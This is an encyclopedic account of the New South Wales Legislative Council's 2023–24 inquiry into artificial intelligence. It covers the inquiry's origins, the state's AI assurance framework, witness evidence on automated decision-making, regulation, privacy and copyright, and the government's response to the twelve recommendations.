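# The New South Wales Legislative Council inquiry into artificial intelligence, 2023–24

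## Why did the upper house hold an AI inquiry, and what rules already existed?

The New South Wales (NSW) Legislative Council inquiry into artificial intelligence covered how AI was affecting Australia's most populous state and how the state government should respond. The Legislative Council is the upper house of the NSW Parliament, and its members use the letters MLC after their names. One of its standing committees, Portfolio Committee No. 1 (Premier and Finance), opened the inquiry in June 2023. The committee received 50 submissions, held two days of public hearings and reported on 25 July 2024 with 12 recommendations.

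A Legislative Council committee can compel people to give evidence and can publish that evidence. *The inadequacy of protections for witnesses to parliamentary committee inquiries* (2024) describes recent NSW inquiries in which some individuals lost their reputations, jobs or money because of the publicity. Once a committee tables its report, the government has three months to reply and may reject the recommendations. A committee cannot make law or compel ministers to act on its recommendations.

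### How the inquiry began

The idea of an AI inquiry predated ChatGPT. In October 2022 Victor Dominello, then minister for customer service and digital government in the Liberal–National government, wrote to the lower house's Law and Safety Committee asking it to examine AI. Weeks earlier, NSW Police had been defending their use of facial recognition. According to InnovationAus' *NSW Parliament backs artificial intelligence inquiry in 2023*, Dominello drafted terms of reference with help from Abigail Boyd, a Greens MLC. The draft was mostly about government use of AI: which systems agencies used or planned to use, whether anyone assessed their ethics, whether they discriminated, and whether existing law and its enforcement could manage the risks.

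The lower-house committee supported the proposal but had less than six months left before the state election, so it recommended that its successor hold the inquiry. Its chair, Ray Williams, conceded that no committee can bind the next one. The government promised, without that caveat, that an inquiry would be held in 2023, in an announcement dated 21 October 2022 and published in the NSW Liberals' *NSW Government welcomes Parliamentary AI Inquiry* (2022).

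A minister had already asked for an inquiry a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, for reasons related to police cameras and government decisions. Labor won the election in March 2023. InnovationAus later described the upper-house inquiry as a response to ChatGPT, which is probably right about its timing and breadth but omits the minister's earlier request.

The new Legislative Council set up its portfolio committees by resolution on 10 May 2023, and Portfolio Committee No. 1 first met on 6 June, as the NSW Legislative Council's *Minutes no. 1* (2023) record. On 22 June three of its members wrote a letter asking for an AI inquiry. They were the chair, Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party; the deputy chair, Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party; and Sarah Kaine of Labor.

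Three signatures were exactly enough. Under the NSW Legislative Council's *Resolution establishing committee* (2025), the founding resolution as the House amended it in March 2025, a committee may refer to itself any matter of public administration within its portfolios. If three members ask in writing, the clerk has to call a meeting within seven days to consider it. The committee met on 27 June, five days after the letter, and adopted its own terms of reference. (AI was not obviously this committee's subject. The 2025 version of the resolution puts digital government under a different one, Portfolio Committee No. 8.)

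The committee referred the inquiry to itself on 27 June 2023, according to a note in the terms of reference that cites the minutes of the House (NSW Legislative Council, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, 2023). The chamber heard a report of the referral the next day, Wednesday 28 June, as recorded on the Council's own blog (The House in Review, *In the House Wednesday 28 June 2023*, 2023). The one inquiry the House agreed to refer to a committee that day was about federal police search warrants. Jeremy Buckingham's *Launch of artificial intelligence (AI) inquiry* therefore wrongly says that the NSW Parliament voted to establish the AI inquiry, and InnovationAus' *NSW Parliament launches inquiry into AI* wrongly says that Parliament approved it on a Wednesday.

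None of this changed what the committee could do, but it meant that the inquiry began with the agreement of a seven-member committee and did not need a majority in the chamber. Even so, Kaine was a member of the governing Labor Party, and Buckingham thanked the government for its support.

### What the committee set out to study

Buckingham, the inquiry's chair, opens his launch page with the question "Will AI end the human race?" and invites the public to have a say. The page cites a statement from the previous month in which AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The official release, the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), quotes him on the need to plan and regulate but does not mention extinction.

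The terms of reference have 14 heads, lettered (a) to (n), and most of them concern the ordinary business of a state government. Heads (a) and (b) call for a general review of AI in NSW, including its opportunities and risks. Head (d), on work, is the most detailed, with separate items for earnings, job security, employment type and status, working patterns and skills. Heads (c), (e), (f) and (g) deal with public services and the people who depend on them. They cover how government and industry use AI and how it affects disadvantaged people, human rights and democratic institutions.

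Items (h), (i) and (j) cover how effective state and federal laws are, whether they are fit for purpose in fields from privacy to intellectual property, and the NSW Government's own AI policies. The last four, (k) to (n), include the experience of other jurisdictions, recommendations, and "any other related matter". The committee did not ask about human extinction, but a witness could have raised it under "risks" in (b) or under the catch-all in (n). The large additions to Dominello's draft were the labour market and the use of AI outside government.

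No party had a majority on the committee. Labor, the governing party, had three members: Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy, who replaced Bob Nanva on 24 August 2023. The Liberals had two, Chris Rath and Jacqui Munro, who replaced Damien Tudehope on 8 September. Buckingham and Borsak came from small parties. Boyd, who had worked on the 2022 draft, joined on 28 June as a participating member, for this inquiry only.

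Besides the submissions and hearings, the committee went on site visits and had a private briefing from Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, and Ian Oppermann, the state government's former chief data scientist. Oppermann had spoken publicly for the government's AI rules, so the committee heard about them from someone with first-hand knowledge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
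| October 2022 | Dominello asks a lower-house committee for an AI inquiry |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Labor wins the state election |
| 22 June 2023 | Buckingham, Borsak and Kaine write their letter |
| 27 June 2023 | The committee adopts its terms of reference |
| 28 June 2023 | The House hears of the inquiry and submissions open |
| 20 October 2023 | Submissions close |
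| 10 April 2024 | The committee receives the Department of Customer Service's corrections to its hearing evidence |
| 25 July 2024 | The committee tables its report |

### The rules for government AI

NSW already had more rules for its own use of AI than other Australian states did. It published an AI Strategy and an AI Ethics Policy in September 2020. The policy has five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability.

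The government then appointed an expert panel. It had 11 members and was the first such body for any government in Australia, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. The panel began as the AI Advisory Committee and first met in April 2021, according to the *Strategy Overview* from Digital NSW, the part of the Department of Customer Service that runs the state's AI policy. It later became the AI Review Committee. That committee dates from 2022, according to a government statement of October 2022, so the panel seems to have given general advice for about a year before it began reviewing individual projects.

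The third piece was the AI Assurance Framework, a risk self-assessment for agencies' AI projects, in force from March 2022. The government announced it a few weeks after the NSW Ombudsman, the independent officer who investigates maladministration by the state's public bodies, revealed that Revenue NSW, which collects fines and debts, had broken the law. Between 2016 and 2019, the agency had unlawfully recovered debts through an automated system with no human oversight. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* reported that in some cases the system emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people.

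Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* (2022), a law firm's guide for agencies and their suppliers, describes how an assessment worked:

1. The agency names "Responsible Officers" of suitable seniority and skill. Four different people answer for the use of the system's outputs, the project's outcomes, its technical performance and its data governance.
2. The team writes down the benefits it expects from the project.
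3. The team works through the framework's questions about risk.
4. It answers further questions under each of the five ethics principles, such as whether the system could cause irreversible harm, whether the data are good enough, and whether anyone can step in when an output looks wrong. If the project fails a question, the team should pause or stop until it has discussed the problem further.
5. The officer looks at the most serious risks and counts how many rate as medium, high or very high in each area.
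6. The officer then chooses one of five levels of control over the project's data, from none to very high.
7. Some projects go to the AI Review Committee. It can recommend ways to reduce the risks. The agency may decline, but should record its reasons.

Teams were to repeat the risk assessment throughout a project. But at every step before the last, the people scoring the risks worked for the agency that wanted the system.

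It is unclear which projects had to take that last step. Gilbert + Tobin say a project had to if it was worth more than $5 million, received money from the Digital Restart Fund (a state program that pays for agencies' digital projects), or still carried a mid-range or higher risk after the team had tried to reduce it. The Ombudsman took the same three conditions as limits on the framework as a whole. On that reading, the framework would not have applied at all to a project that met none of them.

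The department gave yet another account. Its witness Laura Christie mentioned a $5 million threshold at a hearing, but the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) later corrected this. According to the correction, the framework applied to projects of any size and to systems already in operation. Projects above $5 million, or with money from the Fund, also went through a separate assurance process for technology investments, and Digital NSW was still working to build the AI checks into that process. The correction names only the risk score as a reason to send an assessment to the AI Review Committee.

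The department ran the policy, so its account of the scope is probably the one to trust. But that account makes the self-assessment more important, because if the risk score was the only trigger in practice, an expensive system that its own agency rated low-risk could have gone ahead without the outside experts seeing it. Boyd raised a similar case at the hearing. She told the department that police officials had admitted to her that they had done no bias testing on a facial recognition technology, and asked whether the police had simply assessed it as safe themselves. The department replied in writing that she should ask the police.

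The framework bound state agencies but not private firms, and it was optional for local councils. It affected suppliers indirectly, when they sought government work. Oppermann, who called it a "soft stick", explained in 2022 that the government applied it to companies bidding for the state's digital identity program. A bank or an employer that used AI in NSW for its own purposes had duties only under general state and Commonwealth law.

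Even for agencies, it was policy, not statute. The NSW Ombudsman's *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) points out that an agency that ignored it ran one legal risk, because the Ombudsman could treat the failure as unreasonable conduct and find maladministration. This would not have applied to Boyd's example, since police conduct is outside the Ombudsman's jurisdiction.

These rules did not suit ChatGPT well. According to Gilbert + Tobin, agencies did not have to assess widely available commercial AI products that they used without customising them, which seems to cover a public servant typing a question into a chatbot. Digital NSW's website came to list generative AI as within scope, but in August 2023 the Ombudsman's office wrote a provisional policy on such tools for its own staff because it knew of no sector-wide rule. The government was by then revising the framework, which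 it renamed the AI Assessment Framework in 2024.

It was also unclear what counted as AI. Much of the evidence to the inquiry concerned automated decision-making (ADM), meaning a fully or partly automated system that government uses in decisions that affect people. ADM does not always use AI. For example, a program that issues a penalty whenever a payment is thirty days late is ADM, but it only applies a fixed rule. One of the projects in the Ombudsman's submission uses AI to identify the kinds of litter floating towards Sydney Harbour, but it is not ADM because it makes no decisions about people. A tool that used machine learning to rank applicants for public housing would be both AI and ADM.

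Some real systems are harder to classify. Corrective Services NSW developed a scale that uses routine administrative records to estimate how likely a man in custody for domestic violence is to reoffend. The scale is automated and could seriously affect someone's life, but whether it counts as "AI" depends on who defines the term. This mattered to agencies in 2023 because the framework covered AI. The Ombudsman, whose finding against Revenue NSW had been about automation, warned the committee that the framework could miss ADM that used no AI.

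## What did submissions and witnesses tell the committee?

The committee received 50 submissions, including the one containing the Ombudsman's warning, and one supplementary submission. The NSW Government and other state bodies, including the Information and Privacy Commission and the Independent Commission Against Corruption, also made submissions. The rest came from universities, lawyers' associations, the teachers' union, companies, campaign groups and others.

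The committee held its hearings on 8 and 11 March 2024. Scientists from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spoke first on 8 March, and the committee also heard that day from the Business Council of Australia, writers and musicians. The schedule for 11 March, NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024), lists 26 witnesses, including six officials from the departments that ran the government's AI policy, schools and hospitals.

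The Human Technology Institute, the NSW Council for Civil Liberties and the Australian Human Rights Commission gave evidence on the second day without having made a written submission. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made a submission but declined to appear, so members could not question it.

Two groups concerned with the gravest risks from AI made submissions but are not on the witness list. The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, has called for a halt to the development of more dangerous systems. Good Ancestors Policy, which works on risks to future generations, wanted the dangers of AI treated as a high priority. Its own summary, *NSW AI Inquiry*, also raises the concern that the prospect of economic growth could impair a government's judgement when regulating AI.

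Catastrophic risk played a small part in the inquiry, although Buckingham had launched it by asking whether AI would end the human race. Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO warned on the first morning that someone might release a chatbot like ChatGPT with no guardrails in 2024 or 2025. He also thought that foreign powers could use AI to deceive people en masse, according to the NSW Legislative Council's transcript. Both dangers involve people misusing AI, and they fall well short of human extinction.

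### Automated decisions

Revenue NSW's debt recovery gave the committee an actual example of harm from automated decision-making (ADM). The agency can order a bank to pay an overdue fine out of the debtor's account. The statute says that it *may* make such an order, so someone has to decide in each case whether to do it. Nobody made that decision in the automated system, and in November 2021 the Ombudsman published senior counsel's advice that this was unlawful.

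The order would have been unlawful even if the debtor owed the full amount, because the agency had used a program to make a decision that Parliament had assigned to a person. Testing the software for accuracy would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, funded a mapping study to find out what other public bodies were automating. Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which several Australian universities share, asked public bodies about the systems they were using, piloting or planning. Miller released the results on the day of the first hearing, as Sophie Farthing of the Human Technology Institute mentioned the following Monday. Not every body replied, so the study probably missed some systems, but it gave the committee a broader view of the public sector than any single case could.

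Miller gave evidence on the second afternoon, an hour before the officials who ran the AI Assurance Framework. One of his three criticisms of the framework was that it applied only to new projects, not to systems that agencies already had. The department later stated in a correction that it did cover existing systems. Both may be partly right, since a rule can cover old systems without any agency going back to assess them.

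He also objected that few projects reached the AI Review Committee. Edward Santow, a member of that committee, co-director of the Human Technology Institute and a former federal Human Rights Commissioner, partly supported him. Santow praised the framework but told the inquiry that agencies needed better incentives and more capability to apply it conscientiously. His evidence is in the transcript of the second hearing, NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024).

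Miller's remaining criticism, from his submission, was about ADM that used no AI. Lyria Bennett Moses, who directs a centre for technology and law at the University of New South Wales, gave a federal example of the same problem. The Commonwealth's robodebt scheme used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Critics often called it AI. She said that when the Commonwealth launched its AI ethics principles, the argument was that they did not apply to robodebt because it was not AI, which was "technically correct".

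Miller and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney who worked on the mapping study, wanted Parliament to say which decisions may be automated. As the Revenue NSW case shows, when a statute does not specify whether a program may exercise a power, an agency has to guess, and may learn the answer only after using the program on thousands of people. Some Commonwealth statutes already deal with this. The Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions. Such a clause makes the automation lawful but does not by itself ensure good decisions.

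### Can anyone explain what a system decided?

People affected by a government decision often have a legal right to reasons. Santow wanted the law to make clear that this right still applies when an agency uses AI. He argued that an agency should have to give a meaningful answer in plain English, because source code would be useless to most people. He added that generative AI can write a plausible explanation unrelated to how the system reached its result, so in unusual cases someone should also be able to get a technical account and check the plain-English one against it.

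Jason Potts, an economist at RMIT University's Blockchain Innovation Hub, thought it was impossible to explain why an AI model produced a particular output. He told the committee that a trained model is an enormous matrix of numbers and that even its builders do not know the reason and never will. Nobody could therefore comply with rules that require an explanation.

Santow replied by citing a case in which Australia's competition regulator sued Trivago, a hotel comparison website, for misleading customers about which offers were cheapest. The regulator established how the ranking system worked, and won. Santow said investigators could not cross-examine a system as they would a human witness, but they could probe it with adversarial tests and reach what amounts to an understanding of the decision.

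Potts was talking about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. His objection applies much less to the systems that had caused trouble in government by then. Revenue NSW's software, for example, followed rules that its staff could read. Potts and Santow did disagree about large models making decisions about individuals. Santow said an agency should not use a system for high-stakes decisions if it cannot account for them.

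Robert Borsak, the committee's deputy chair, asked whether all AI code should be open. Bennett Moses doubted that this would tell people what they needed to know. If the government proposed to use facial recognition, she would want to know whether it worked equally well on people of different sexes and ethnic backgrounds. Finding out would require testing the system on a diverse set of faces rather than reading its code. She suggested that the government insist on the right kind of information for each system when buying it. Police officials had told Boyd that they had done no bias testing, so they lacked the evidence that Bennett Moses considered most important.

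### A new AI Act or existing law?

Bennett Moses gave the most detailed criticism of a dedicated AI Act. Her main objection was that "AI" is too unstable a category to regulate. The drafters of the European Union's AI Act had repeatedly changed their definition as the technology changed, and the version current in March 2024 depended on whether a system "infers". She was not sure that large language models did. A business whose system was equally risky but outside the definition would escape the duties, and others would redesign their products to fall outside it.

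She compared this with an old attempt to protect the music industry. When tapes made copying easy, the Commonwealth wrote a scheme into copyright law that taxed blank tapes and passed the money to the industry. Then came CDs, which the scheme did not cover. (The High Court struck the levy down in 1993, so it did not solve the tape problem either. But the law was still tied to a medium that was about to disappear.)

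Bennett Moses preferred the approach Switzerland was exploring, which starts from each existing area of law. In liability for harm, for example, lawyers would ask where the present rules already give the right result when AI is involved, and where the result is uncertain or wrong. Parliament would then change only the rules in the second group.

In the NSW Parliament transcript, Bennett Moses's clearest example of a law that needs changing is discrimination law. The law forbids an employer to reject someone because of race, but a recruitment system may use a pattern in its data to recommend CVs and unintentionally exclude people of one race. Bennett Moses thought the law would need different wording to prevent this consistently. NSW was reviewing its Anti-Discrimination Act at the time, but the review's terms of reference did not mention machine learning.

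Aaron Lane, a law lecturer at RMIT, agreed that the state did not need an AI Act. He said that if AI caused a problem in administrative law, Parliament should fix it there. He also criticised the idea, then gaining support abroad, that a company should need a licence to release a large language model. The Business Council also opposed a dedicated AI Act.

These opponents differed in how much regulation they wanted. Lane and Potts described themselves as technology optimists and wanted governments to act on specific problems. Bennett Moses thought that many areas of law needed review, so her position could lead to a great deal of new law without "AI" in the title. The NSW Bar Association was open to a dedicated Act where gaps remained. In practice, this is fairly close to Bennett Moses's view, because both approaches begin by searching existing law.

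Her colleague Kayleen Manwaring saw a difficulty with relying on that search, because regulators can only apply consumer or insurance law to conduct they know about, and technology companies keep much of what they do secret as commercially confidential. She said no government had been especially good at overcoming this secrecy. Regulators might need a new power to demand information, whichever statute contains it.

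### Should NSW copy the European Union?

Hajkowicz, who had helped write Australia's national AI ethics framework, thought NSW should study the EU's AI Act closely and use the work behind it, but not copy it exactly. Some of his colleagues thought a near-copy was possible. He had found ethical principles easy to write, and the ones in Australia's framework closely matched those of almost every country his team examined, including China. But governments differed over what the principles meant in particular cases. This counts against copying a foreign statute word for word, since agreeing on a principle of accountability does not determine who should pay when an Australian business's chatbot misleads a customer.

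Hajkowicz thought existing law could often answer that question. In a recent Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares. The airline tried to blame the chatbot and lost. In his view, the people who build or misuse a system stay accountable under the law, though he admitted that much remained to work out.

Santow approved of the European approach's basis in international human rights law, a feature Bennett Moses had not criticised. He said NSW policy had the same basis, and that this law already set out many of the things a government must not do. The European Parliament did not approve the Act until 13 March 2024, two days after the second hearing, so witnesses could argue about its drafting but had no evidence yet of how it worked.

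### Which uses should be off limits?

The argument about bans was most concrete on police use of facial recognition. Santow described one camp that wanted to ban it in all circumstances and another that wanted police to use it as they liked. He proposed identifying the uses where the technology was least reliable and the danger to human rights was greatest, and prohibiting some of them. Police could otherwise use it within limits, if they had dealt with the risks in advance. As Human Rights Commissioner, he had recommended in 2021 that governments suspend high-risk uses until they had passed laws to protect people.

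The strength of his proposal is that it requires better evidence for riskier uses. A match that a prosecutor uses in court to identify a bank robber needs far better evidence behind it than one that unlocks a phone. But someone has to decide which police uses are dangerous, and under the NSW framework the police themselves made the first assessment.

Bennett Moses thought most prohibitions should apply to an outcome, such as a racist hiring decision, whether a person or a machine produced it. She accepted a few exceptions where the technology itself was the ethical problem. The law bans human cloning, for example, even though identical twins occur naturally. It might similarly ban weapons from making the decision to kill without an accountable human, though she noted that this would probably be a matter for the Commonwealth.

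Lane was more reluctant to set limits on AI early. He pointed out that electricity was first used for lighting, and that nobody then could have listed all the appliances to come. Some limits, he argued, would have to be discovered through experiment. This argument is fair for unfamiliar uses but weaker for automated debt recovery or police cameras, which NSW already had experience with.

Borsak asked whether AI should be kept out of elections altogether. NSW had stopped using its online voting system after it failed at the 2021 council elections, and he did not trust systems that nobody could inspect. Santow answered that a technology fundamental to democracy is not ready if people cannot get a basic understanding of how it works. Bennett Moses added that people who count ballots make scattered mistakes that roughly cancel out, while a fault in a voting system could affect the whole count.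 Open code would help security researchers look for such faults but would not guarantee that they would find them.

Potts expected AI to affect elections mainly through campaign advertising and through voters asking a chatbot whom to support. He thought better detection would solve the problem of deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Santow saw no basis for that confidence. Three days earlier, Hajkowicz had said that much AI-generated material could not be detected, and had suggested that the committee look at compulsory watermarks.

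### Privacy

Salinger Privacy, a consultancy, and the Information and Privacy Commission, the state's privacy regulator, disagreed over whether NSW needed to reform its privacy law to deal with AI. The technical evidence suggests that new rights would not be enough unless lawmakers also considered how to enforce them. Cameron Murphy, a Labor member, asked CSIRO's Paul Tyler about a "right to be forgotten", under which people can have information about them deleted. Tyler explained that a trained model does not store a person's details in one place where an engineer could delete them. Researchers had tried to make large models forget, but a clever prompt could often recover the information. He knew of no real technical solution, according to the NSW Legislative Council's record of the first hearing.

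If deletion is unreliable, the better protection is to control what goes into a model. Adam Bridgeman of the University of Sydney said researchers had already put sensitive or commercial data into AI tools and lost control of it. He said a PhD student who only wanted help with a paragraph might enter medical records. In response, the university bought closed systems under strict contracts, but it found free tools in a web browser much harder to control.

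State privacy law could address only part of this. It governs public bodies in NSW, including public universities, while the Commonwealth's Privacy Act covers most large companies. A stricter state Act could stop a hospital from giving patient records to a chatbot, but it would have less effect on the company that ran the chatbot.

### Teachers, writers and musicians

Amber Flohm of the NSW Teachers Federation, which represents more than 60,000 public school teachers, worried that companies could sell AI products to one principal at a time. She wanted the Department of Education to check the products centrally for privacy and fairness. Public schools had banned ChatGPT, and the department was testing its own chatbot in 16 of them. Australia had agreed a national framework for AI in schools a few months earlier, but research with the University of Sydney suggested that teachers did not know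 about it. Flohm would have been glad to let AI mark multiple-choice tests, provided that teachers kept control of teaching and assessment. Writers and musicians objected to AI companies training models on their work without permission or payment, and feared that the resulting products would compete with them.

### State action or national rules?

Copyright, the main concern of the writers and musicians, is a Commonwealth responsibility, so NSW could do little for them except press for change. On other subjects the state had a choice. Jacqui Munro, a Liberal member, asked whether it should make its own rules or simply respond to the Commonwealth. Hajkowicz said companies he worked with had looked at the NSW framework and wondered whether it applied to them, whether Victoria would write another, and whether they should follow federal rules instead. He expected almost every company to be using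 AI soon, so he wanted the states to avoid complicating the rules. He thought NSW could gain a lot by using AI to improve its own services.

Santow wanted reform in NSW without delay. He proposed basing it on accountability, transparency and testing. The Commonwealth was using the same principles for its own reforms, so this would reduce the risk of conflicting rules. The case for waiting for a national law is strongest for companies that sell the same product across Australia. It is much weaker for the state's own decisions about fines, policing or public housing, because NSW makes the laws that give its agencies those powers, and a national AI law would not necessarily change them.

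## What did the committee recommend, and what has the government done?

The committee mostly agreed with the witnesses who wanted to start from existing law. In its July 2024 report, it concluded that existing law covers much of what people do with AI, but that AI still raises problems that may need specific rules. It did not recommend an AI Act or ask the government to ban any use of AI, although Santow had wanted to prohibit some police uses of facial recognition.

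The committee also concluded that a human must stay "in the loop", meaning that a person checks what a system produces or can overrule it. How much protection this gives depends on what the person does. One example is Transport for NSW's camera system for catching people without seatbelts, which was among the first projects the AI Review Committee examined. The state's Audit Office described the system in a 2026 report, summarised in IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. No human sees most of the images, and the agency promptly deletes those without an offence. The system crops and pixelates the rest before passing them on, and at least three people review each possible offence before anyone is fined.

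Transport for NSW has put its human checks where a mistake would hurt someone. Nobody checks the images in which the software found no offence, but a mistake there only means that someone escapes a fine. Requiring "a human in the loop" does not by itself ensure that checks are placed where they prevent harm, because an official who approves hundreds of outputs an hour would also meet the requirement.

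The government replied in October 2024. It supported four of the 12 recommendations and another four in principle, which usually means it accepted the aim without promising the exact measure. It noted two for further consideration, refused one, and left the remaining one, on a new parliamentary committee, to the Legislative Council. This tally is a poor guide to how much changed, because some recommendations asked for far more than others. Lobbying the Commonwealth about copyright, for example, is much easier than listing every automated decision system in the state.

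### What the government accepted and refused

On copyright, the committee asked the state to press the Commonwealth for stronger protection of creative workers, and the government agreed. The Australian Writers' Guild praised the government's clear support for artists in *AWG welcomes NSW Government response to AI recommendations*. In October 2025 the federal attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception that would have let AI companies train models on Australian works without permission. Creative industries across the country had campaigned for this, so it is hard to credit NSW with much of the result. The decision does little about works that companies copy overseas.

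Progress on procurement has been slow. Bennett Moses suggested that agencies insist on the right information about each system when they buy it. The Office for AI, which the government created in September 2025, planned more guidance on procurement and privacy, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. But the Audit Office examined ten agencies that used AI heavily and found that only one had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. Most did not track their AI spending centrally. The Audit Office noted that suppliers were moving from a fixed price per user to charges based on how much text a model processes, so an agency without central tracking may not notice its costs rising.

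The committee made recommendations about teachers and the courts. The teachers' union had told it that teachers did not know about the national framework for AI in schools. Courts are independent of ministers, and the Supreme Court of NSW wrote its own rules. Its practice note, in force since February 2025, forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, because these should contain what the witness knows.

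The committee recommended a public education campaign about AI, despite Jacqui Munro's attempt to delete the recommendation, but the government refused to run one. The committee evidently thought the campaign important, since the press release for the report, the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024), mentions education campaigns before any other measure. A campaign could have warned people about deepfakes and chatbot errors, but it would have been less useful for teaching them to spot fabricated material. Hajkowicz had told the committee that much of this material could not be detected.

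Munro had more success with her motion that the state set up an AI research institute. The committee changed it into a recommendation that the government extend its existing partnerships with academics, experts and industry. This was a considerably smaller request, because an institute would have needed its own budget and staff.

The committee also wanted a consistent approach to AI across Australia. Governments had begun work on this before the committee reported. In June 2024 the Commonwealth, states and territories agreed on a national framework for assuring AI in government. NSW's own safeguards were the foundation of the framework, according to the NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*. The framework covers only governments' own use of AI, so it would not have helped the companies that Hajkowicz described.

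### Looking for gaps in the law

The committee recommended a regulatory gap analysis, a review of existing law to find where it already covers AI, where it needs amending and where new law is needed. It did not choose between the witnesses' competing ideas for new legislation. The gap analysis was close to Bennett Moses's method, and the Bar Association could accept it too.

The recommendation was closely connected with Commonwealth plans for "mandatory guardrails", which are legal duties for people who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. In September 2024, two months after the committee reported, the Commonwealth published a proposal for ten guardrails, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and telling people when they are dealing with AI. The Commonwealth could have written these duties into existing laws, passed a framework law to connect those laws, or passed a single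 AI Act. It made sense for NSW to wait for the Commonwealth to choose, because a state law might have duplicated or contradicted a federal one.

The Commonwealth then dropped that plan, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing law and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) replied to a Senate committee that had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. The reply follows the themes of the National AI Plan, which are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

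This removed the main reason for NSW to wait and made the analysis more useful. If Australia is going to rely on existing law, someone has to check whether that law works, and much of it is state law. For example, only NSW can amend its Anti-Discrimination Act to deal with the recruitment systems that Bennett Moses described.

The NSW Government said it would carry out the gap analysis under commitment 26 of its NSW Digital Strategy. Digital NSW has since released a progress report on the strategy, but the government does not appear to have published the analysis. It may have done some of the work internally, but without a published result, companies and the public cannot tell which laws it considers adequate.

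### A standing committee on technology

The committee recommended a joint standing committee on technology because AI would keep changing after the inquiry ended. The new committee would have members from both houses and continue from one inquiry to the next. Ministers could not create it themselves, because each house decides on its own committees. The government left the matter to the Legislative Council.

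It is unclear whether the Council ever acted on this. In early 2026 it began an inquiry into data centres, which *The NSW Legislative Council's inquiry into data centres* (Kwak, Nicotra and Leung, 2026) describes as the first of its kind in Australia. The existing Public Accountability and Works Committee took on the inquiry, although a joint technology committee would have been a natural choice. This suggests that no technology committee was available, though the Council may have preferred the existing committee even if one was.

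The existing committees can evidently hold inquiries into technology, so the Council may have seen little need for another committee. A standing committee would mainly have helped with follow-up, for instance by asking every year whether the government had finished the gap analysis.

### A public register of automated decisions

Sarah Kaine moved to add the recommendation for a public register of automated decision-making, and the committee agreed. A register would have let people who received a penalty check whether a program had helped to issue it. The Ombudsman's mapping study included a similar public list, but it would soon be out of date.

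Kaine's own party was in government, but the government doubted that a register of all ADM was a good idea and offered to consider a register of high-risk uses instead. There is a reasonable case for the narrower register, because a full one could contain many simple systems, such as one that checks whether an applicant is old enough for a concession card. Agencies would have to keep every entry up to date, and readers might struggle to find the few that mattered.

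The weakness of the narrower register is that someone has to decide beforehand which uses are high-risk. Before the Ombudsman investigated, Revenue NSW's debt recovery system could have looked like a simple program that applied clear rules to people who owed money. An agency that did not recognise the danger would have left the system off the register, where outsiders might otherwise have noticed it.

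The government moved some way towards openness in December 2024, when Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) tasked agencies with publishing regular transparency reports on high-risk or customer-facing AI systems. The reports should cover each system's purpose, performance and governance, and any incidents, which is more than a simple register would contain. But a person would have to know which agency's report to look for, and because the guidance is about AI, it could miss automated decision-making that only applies fixed rules.

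### Changes to the risk assessment

The government has revised the AI Assurance Framework twice since the hearings. The 2024 revision, which also renamed it, connected the framework to the state's process for checking large digital projects. The AI Review Committee would consider projects that both cost more than $5 million and were higher-risk. Gilbert + Tobin had described cost and risk as separate reasons for review in the 2022 version, so fewer projects would qualify if both were required. On this wording, a $1 million system that could seriously harm people would not have qualified.

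Pollock (2026) reported in late January, in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, that the Office for AI had carried out a more thorough redesign of the framework with Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO. The new version aligns with the national framework and with the EU's AI Act. It applies to NSW agencies, and the state has not passed an AI Act for everyone else.

Under the 2022 framework, an official assessed the risks and chose a level of control. Now the official answers a set of questions, and the answers automatically determine the level of oversight. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that this could cut an assessment from days to less than half an hour. According to the NSW Government's announcement, *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, the framework also identifies when an agency needs extra safeguards, such as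 bias testing or a human rights check. The announcement gives a chatbot as an example of a high-risk system that would go to the AI Review Committee.

Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* describes what an agency does after assessing an AI system. The agency records who approved the assessment and saves a copy. If the system is rated high or critical risk, the agency must add it to its own AI register and refer it to the AI Review Committee, apparently regardless of the system's cost. The agency must also repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, data or purpose change, or when staff begin to use it for a different kind of decision. The agency can also answer an optional set of questions meant to find more risks and match them with safeguards.

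These changes partly address the problem Boyd raised about police facial recognition. An official can no longer look at a list of serious risks and choose a low level of control. But the agency's staff still answer the questions, so a careless or overly optimistic answer can still produce a low rating. The faster assessment is an improvement only if half an hour is enough to find out whether a system works equally well for everyone it affects.

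The Audit Office examined 15 AI projects and reported that agencies had assessed 13 under the framework. The other two had started before the framework existed. Four of the 15 had no assessment of cyber risk. All ten agencies kept an AI register, but the registers were incomplete, and some of the AI in use was not in any inventory.

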